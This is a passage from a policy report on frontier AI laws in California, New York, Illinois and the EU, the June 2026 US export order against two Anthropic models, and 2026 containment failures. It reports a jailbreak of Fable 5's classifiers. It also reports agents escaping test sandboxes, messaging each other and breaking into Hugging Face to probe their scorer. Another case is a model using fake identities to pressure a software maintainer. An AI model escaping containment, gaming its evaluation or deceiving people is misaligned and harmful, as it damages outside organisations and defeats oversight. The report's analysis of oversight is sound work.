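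The bill also applied to companies that rent out computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster could reach the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days at full speed. The companies had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

Independent auditors would have checked developers every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Incidents would have included the theft or escape of model weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided that the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

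If a violation harmed people or property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30 per cent for a later violation. If that computation cost $100 million, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. The bill therefore addressed all five questions, although only a court could have ordered a stop.

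### The dispute and the veto

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill. Wiener and other supporters pointed out that the largest companies had already promised to test their models and protect the weights, so the bill mostly required them to keep those promises. Anthropic requested changes. After the legislature made some of them, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

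OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle national security risks. According to the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and endangered California's position as the industry's global hub. Others objected that a company might not know what "reasonable care" meant until a court interpreted it after an accident. But California already applies a similar standard to almost everyone. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill cited the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

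The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled, but the duty of care extended to altered copies in other people's hands. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other defenders of open models objected that a company that published its weights would have to take precautions against modifications it could neither see nor reverse. The company might stop publishing, and university researchers would then lose models they could study in detail. Supporters could answer that a developer should consider such modifications before publishing, because it cannot recall the weights afterward.

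Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system operated in a risky setting or handled sensitive data, and imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system. He wrote that any framework had to be based on evidence and keep pace with the technology.

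Newsom was right that the bill would have missed cheap models, since the agency could not have lowered the $100 million floor. His other complaint was an argument for a different law, one that regulates particular uses. But a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, for example if someone steals it. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

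Three groups that had backed the bill called the veto a setback for responsible AI development (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). On the same day, the governor announced that he had recruited experts, including Li, to help the state develop safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

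### California's second attempt

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model by the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations, so the governor's objection to size as a trigger can't have been decisive. The duties changed far more, with SB 53 dropping the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, ban on using a dangerous model, outside audits and rules for computing clusters.

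*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the law's full text in a public database of AI laws, places most of its requirements on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must comply with its framework and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

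Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and it forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

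An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that date would give an auditing industry time to develop. The final law omits the audit requirement. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter measure, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended version, which dropped the ban, on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended act as closely tracking California's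 law in many respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York kept two stronger features. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. The office could add detail as the technology changes without returning to the legislature. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

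The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 7 July 2026. Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's wording, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. The audits start in 2028, as does the duty to publish and follow a framework.

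The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and the developer publishes the report with redactions. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the unredacted report, but Illinois lets the developer keep the redactions even when officials ask for the report.

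This kind of audit tests whether a company follows its framework. If the framework allows a dangerous experiment, the auditor can confirm that the company ran it as planned.

From January 2027, Illinois also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Unlike with a safety licence, the state cannot reject the statement on the ground that a model is unsafe.

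Two other California bills dealt with who should check AI developers. SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify developers. The original bill would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm their models caused. That would encourage developers to submit to inspection, but it would weaken the threat of a lawsuit, and certifiers competing for developers' business might be lenient. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register would help developers find an auditor but would not require them to hire one.

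### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make models released before that date comply. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which are at least as capable as the most advanced models and could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

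A provider of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay and adequately secure both the model and the equipment that runs it. The Act requires the company to reduce the risks, while the state laws require it to publish a plan and follow it. Words such as "adequate" leave much open to interpretation.

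The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to examine four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the company must hold it back, restrict it or add safeguards until the risk is acceptable. Before putting a model on the market, the company must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test the model.

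OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies.

For the first year, companies had duties that the Commission could not enforce. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to take the following steps:

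1. It can demand documents and information from a company.
2. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, and can require access to the model and its source code.
3. It can open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding.
4. It can require the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
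5. It can impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses a request for information or gives a misleading answer, even before the last step. That makes the early stages more useful than a regulator's letter would be in California, where SB 53 gives officials no comparable power to demand documents. The third step is unusual because it offers a direct way to turn a company's promise into an obligation.

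### The laws compared

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models nationwide. Congress could still displace these laws, which a later section covers. The table compares the state laws with the EU's AI Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
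|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged? | Providers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Much the same developers as in California | Much the same developers as in California |
| What triggers the duty? | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^26 operations |
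| Who checks? | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | State officials, who receive reports but do not inspect | A new state office, without compulsory outside audits | Independent auditors from 2028, and state officials who receive reports |
| Who can order a stop? | The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market | No agency; the attorney general can sue for a penalty | No agency; the attorney general can sue for a penalty | No agency; the attorney general can sue for a penalty |
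| What does a breach cost? | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### Plans, reports and isolation

A law can require a company to publish a safety plan without requiring it to isolate anything. A large developer's plan might still say, "We test models with advanced hacking skills only on machines without internet access."

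California requires the developer to write and publish a framework, and to follow it. If the developer commits in its framework to keeping test machines offline and an engineer connects one to the internet, it has failed to comply and could owe up to $1 million, even if the connection caused no harm.

But SB 53 doesn't require the framework to include that sentence. If the framework said only that the company "uses appropriate environments for testing", the same connection might not break any rule. A developer that finds isolation inconvenient can delete the sentence and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore have an incentive to write vaguely, because precise promises expose them to more liability.

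Reporting is a separate duty. If the model in this test got onto the internet and broke into another company's server but hurt nobody, the developer would probably have to report it only if the break-in involved a certain kind of deception. California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same four ways. Stolen weights and loss of control over a model count only if death or injury results. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the threshold is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

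SB 1047 might have required developers to report a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems, because its definition of a reportable incident included a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The EU's Code explicitly counts such copying as a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days.

None of the three state laws requires isolation. The EU's Act comes closest to requiring containment in the narrow sense. The Act itself does not mention sandboxes, but its Code lists them among the security measures expected of signatories, to reduce the risk that a model will copy itself out. A signatory can use a different measure if it protects the model equally well.

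Lawmakers have a reason for that restraint, since a statute describing a particular sandbox could soon be out of date. They could avoid this by requiring a result, such as that no test may affect outside computers without permission, and letting the company choose the method, but no state has done so.

### Internal use and the power to stop

The state laws regulate internal deployment mainly by requiring developers to document and report its risks. Under SB 53 and SB 315, a large developer's framework must cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are confidential.

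A quarterly summary can arrive too late to matter, because a model could go from first internal use to public announcement between two summaries. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using an early version internally. Even if a summary described an alarming risk, the officials who read it could not order the company to stop. Of these American measures, only SB 1047, which never became law, would have banned risky internal use outright.

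Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can have a model taken off the market, which makes it the only authority under these laws with an explicit power to stop anything. The power suits a product that customers already use but is a poor fit for a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, since there may be nothing to withdraw. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such a model.

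SB 53 itself provides only a financial penalty. California's attorney general could seek an injunction under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, but a dangerous test would probably end before the court case did.

### The cost of a breach

Anthropic stated in May 2026 that its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion. That averages about $129 million a day, or $89,000 a minute. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to bring in enough to cover each maximum penalty.

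| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, a full year without a disclosure statement, at $1,000 a day | $365,000 | 4 minutes |
| California, any violation; New York and Illinois, a first violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, a later violation | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), a first violation involving a model with $1 billion of training computation | $100 million | 19 hours |
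| EU, 3% of $47 billion | $1.41 billion | 11 days |

Delaying a model's release can cost a company more than the state penalties. If a new model would bring in 1 per cent of this company's revenue, holding it back for one day would cost about $1.3 million in sales, while the largest fine California can impose for a single violation is $1 million. A regulator would also have to discover the violation and win the case. If it did both half the time, the expected fine would be $500,000.

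A fixed maximum penalty is a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is more than 17 hours of revenue. The EU's maximum is a percentage that grows with the company's revenue, so it remains a serious threat to the largest developers.

The EU figure in the table is probably too high for Anthropic, because the Commission would calculate the limit from the previous financial year's worldwide turnover, and a fast-growing company's run rate can be several times that. If the turnover was $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. All the figures in the table are also maximums. The state laws tie the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the Commission must keep its fines proportionate. But the American limits apply to each violation, so a company that breaks several rules could owe several times as much.

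Besides any fine, a company that a state sues for ignoring its own safety framework may lose customers who handle sensitive data and staff who joined because of its promises. People injured by its model could cite the breach in their own lawsuits, where damages might far exceed $1 million. These consequences depend on someone discovering the breach. In Illinois an auditor may do that from 2028, but in California it will often take an employee willing to report it.

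## The US order that took two models offline, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to two of its models without a licence, and the company switched both off for all customers worldwide. None of the AI laws in the previous section gave an American agency this power. The department relied instead on export-control law. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that rejected compulsory licences for AI models.

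### A voluntary framework

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer could let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it.

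Trump's order specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the review was too short to find the risks. However, another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing law, including the Commerce Department's control over exports.

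### From a jailbreak to a shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A user who got past Fable 5's classifiers might gain access to abilities that Anthropic had meant only for those partners.

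Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to do this in part. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury secretary Bessent about the findings. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

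On the morning of 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable and failed, an official told Axios. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received the formal order by letter at 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline, and disabled the models within hours.

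Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that, "until further notice", Anthropic would need an individual licence to export or transfer either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). He also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

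### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls are usually published rules that apply to every exporter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that these letters often came before broader public restrictions, but describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

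Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

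Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa studies a controlled model's weights in San Francisco, the company has exported technology to Canada under the rule. A Canadian colleague with permanent residency could do the same work without a licence, because the rule does not treat US citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.

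Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston could still have used Fable. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many customers had also built its models into their own software, and Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model through that software. Anthropic had no time to build a system for sorting users, so it removed access for everyone.

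### The five questions

The table compares the voluntary framework in Trump's executive order with the letter.

| Question | Framework in the executive order | Letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who is obliged? | Nobody, because developers choose whether to take part | Anthropic |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing; a classified test determines which models the framework covers | Giving a foreign person access to either model |
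| Who checks? | Government evaluators, if the developer gives them access | BIS, which decides on licence applications |
| Who can order a stop? | Nobody | The Commerce Department, with immediate effect |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing | Criminal and civil penalties |

The letter applied only to Anthropic. It listed what the company could no longer do but did not explain what had made these two models too dangerous to share. Another developer could not learn from it which hacking skills, or how serious a jailbreak, would lead to a similar order.

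On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria for reversing it. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, and whether the department had followed the public notice and interagency process they believed the 2018 act required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

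The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, answered some of these questions at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had done the assessment work. He also said an is-informed letter did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Skipping that review saved time but removed a chance for other officials to question the evidence.

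### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, made much of the public case for the order. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a "cyber weapon" work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account, in which the export control was a last resort. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that officials were also concerned about unauthorised Chinese access. If Sacks was right about the danger, the government had good reason to act before a public consultation, because hackers could have used the jailbreak in the meantime.

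Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If the tests were sound, keeping Fable from foreigners would not have kept this skill from China.

Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong, but the government's evaluation was not public, so outsiders could not compare the two sides' evidence. The tests also did not rule out a more serious jailbreak. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

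Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to establish a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and argued that this order met none of those conditions. It also warned that if every company had to withdraw models over a single narrow jailbreak, almost all new releases would stop, because no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

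Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for such a blocking power earlier that month, with protections against political favouritism. The order raised that concern because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new restrictions. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but without a published standard the government could not easily show that it had treated Anthropic like any other developer.

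Cybersecurity specialists worried about the effect on defenders, who use these models to find flaws before attackers do. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to the government that nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. They argued that it was dangerous to take good tools from defenders without a good reason while America's adversaries were advancing. Stamos also feared a precedent that would bar American models from defensive security research.

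According to SecurityWeek, the signatories described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Anthropic's own claims make that hard to accept for Mythos 5, which the company described as better at this work than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The objection is stronger for Fable, if its safeguards worked. The order hurt defenders either way, because it cut off the partners using Mythos as well as the public.

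### Whether using a model is an export

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the order's legal framework plausible at first sight, but its reach was uncertain. Model weights are the easiest part to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, and customers only send questions and receive answers. A control on weights alone would have affected the company's foreign employees but almost none of its customers.

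BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this power.

The government had two possible replies. Rozenshtein suggested one, that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That would support controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

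The government could also have argued that a foreign company might use a model's answers to train an imitation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The regulations do not treat handing over object code as a release of the source code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a great deal of work.

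Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

### The terms of the return

Lutnick first relaxed the controls on 26 June, in a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable remained. Lutnick could change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

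The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable was back online on 1 July. Lutnick confirmed the change on X, writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

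Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. The scale could supply part of the missing standard, but the companies were writing it themselves and nobody was required to follow it.

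The government also influenced OpenAI without a formal order. The company initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). When a member of Congress asked in July how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process. Taking part was still legally voluntary, but a company that refused had reason to fear receiving a similar letter.

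### Access and containment

The government had shown that it could end access to a model within hours. It did so by controlling who could use the models, not what the models could reach. The order did not require Anthropic to sandbox them, disconnect them from its own systems or stop training their successors. Inside the company, American employees could legally keep running both models, but foreign employees could not. Rozenshtein pointed out that this might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

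A licence requirement for foreign users would have done little to stop a model from breaking out of a test at Anthropic and attacking another company's computers. Compliance with an order covering internal tests would also have been much harder to check than Fable's withdrawal, which any customer could see, because only the developer could see whether its test machines were connected to the internet. A power to shut down a system inside the company would need a different legal basis, which some of the bills in a later section would provide.

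## Containment failures at the AI companies, April to September 2026

On 26 June 2026, while the Commerce Department's controls on Fable were in force, AI agents in a test at OpenAI took administrator control of one of the company's servers. Two weeks later, agents in the same series of tests broke into another company's systems. Over the summer, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also attacked outside organisations during tests.

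Most of these incidents happened in tests of hacking skill. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model can be, so they switch off the filters that would make the public version refuse such tasks. The sandbox is then the main safeguard keeping the model away from real targets.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Agents could connect only to an internal server, from which they could install ordinary software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that server, used it to exchange messages with each other and reached the internet.

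OpenAI's agents escaped containment on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI found that they had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken passwords and other credentials, seen some private data and downloaded four private collections of source code. By 19 July, agents also had administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

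Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was. Hugging Face had found no tampering with the public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. OpenAI discovered its link to the attack on 20 July, after an alert about its own network led staff to stolen credentials that Hugging Face recognised. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day and reported no effect on its customers.

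OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the secret codes, but their messages show they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

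OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that it could continue. On 5 July staff shut down the software server after discovering that agents had taken it over. They rebuilt it and testing resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had both missed signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that the people handling the July shutdown did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. It also calculated that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.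 OpenAI already monitored much of its other work this way, but not these tests.

### Anthropic, Meta and a shared contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own past test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation. All three happened in test environments run by Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models therefore did not have to get past any barrier to reach the internet.

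Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. In about an hour, 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third company and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually kept going when Anthropic reran it from points in the same episode.

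The first search missed some records. While assembling material for METR in August, Anthropic came across more test runs with internet access and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Other Irregular customers disclosed similar incidents. On 4 August OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in one of Irregular's tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta made its disclosure the same week. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Meta's models had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations. Irregular attributed Meta's case to the fault Anthropic had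 already described, according to ComplexDiscovery. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer.

### Detection and disclosure

On 18 June an AI system gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received notice on 10 September. The interval covers the last 12 days of June, 31 days each in July and August, and 10 days in September:

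12 + 31 + 31 + 10 = 84 days

The table compares the main incidents, including a British government test described below. A dash means that there is no firm date or finder.

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester knew | Who found it | Those affected told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 8 July; break-in from 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
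| Anthropic, three organisations | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | Anthropic | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August or September | Anthropic | By the time of the announcement | September |
| OpenAI at Irregular | July | – | Irregular | – | 4 August |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | – | 10 September | – |
| UK government test | 25 July | 28 July | The testers | Before the announcement | 4 August |

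A delay of this kind includes the time a developer takes to discover the incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. Anthropic took about three months to discover the April incident, the earliest of the three it disclosed in July, and then three days to give notice. The two dates in the Medicare case don't show how much of the 84 days went to discovery and how much to notice. If the developer knew from the start, it waited more than five times as long as the 15 days California allows for reporting a critical safety incident.

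The difference matters because a reporting deadline usually runs from discovery. Even a 24-hour deadline would have shortened Anthropic's delay by only about two days, while better monitoring would have saved far more time. The victims could not be relied on to report the break-ins either. By 30 July Anthropic had contacted two of its three victims, and neither had noticed the break-in. Hugging Face did notice, but it is a technology company that uses AI to monitor its own systems.

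### The UK institute's test

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs (about 8 per cent).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

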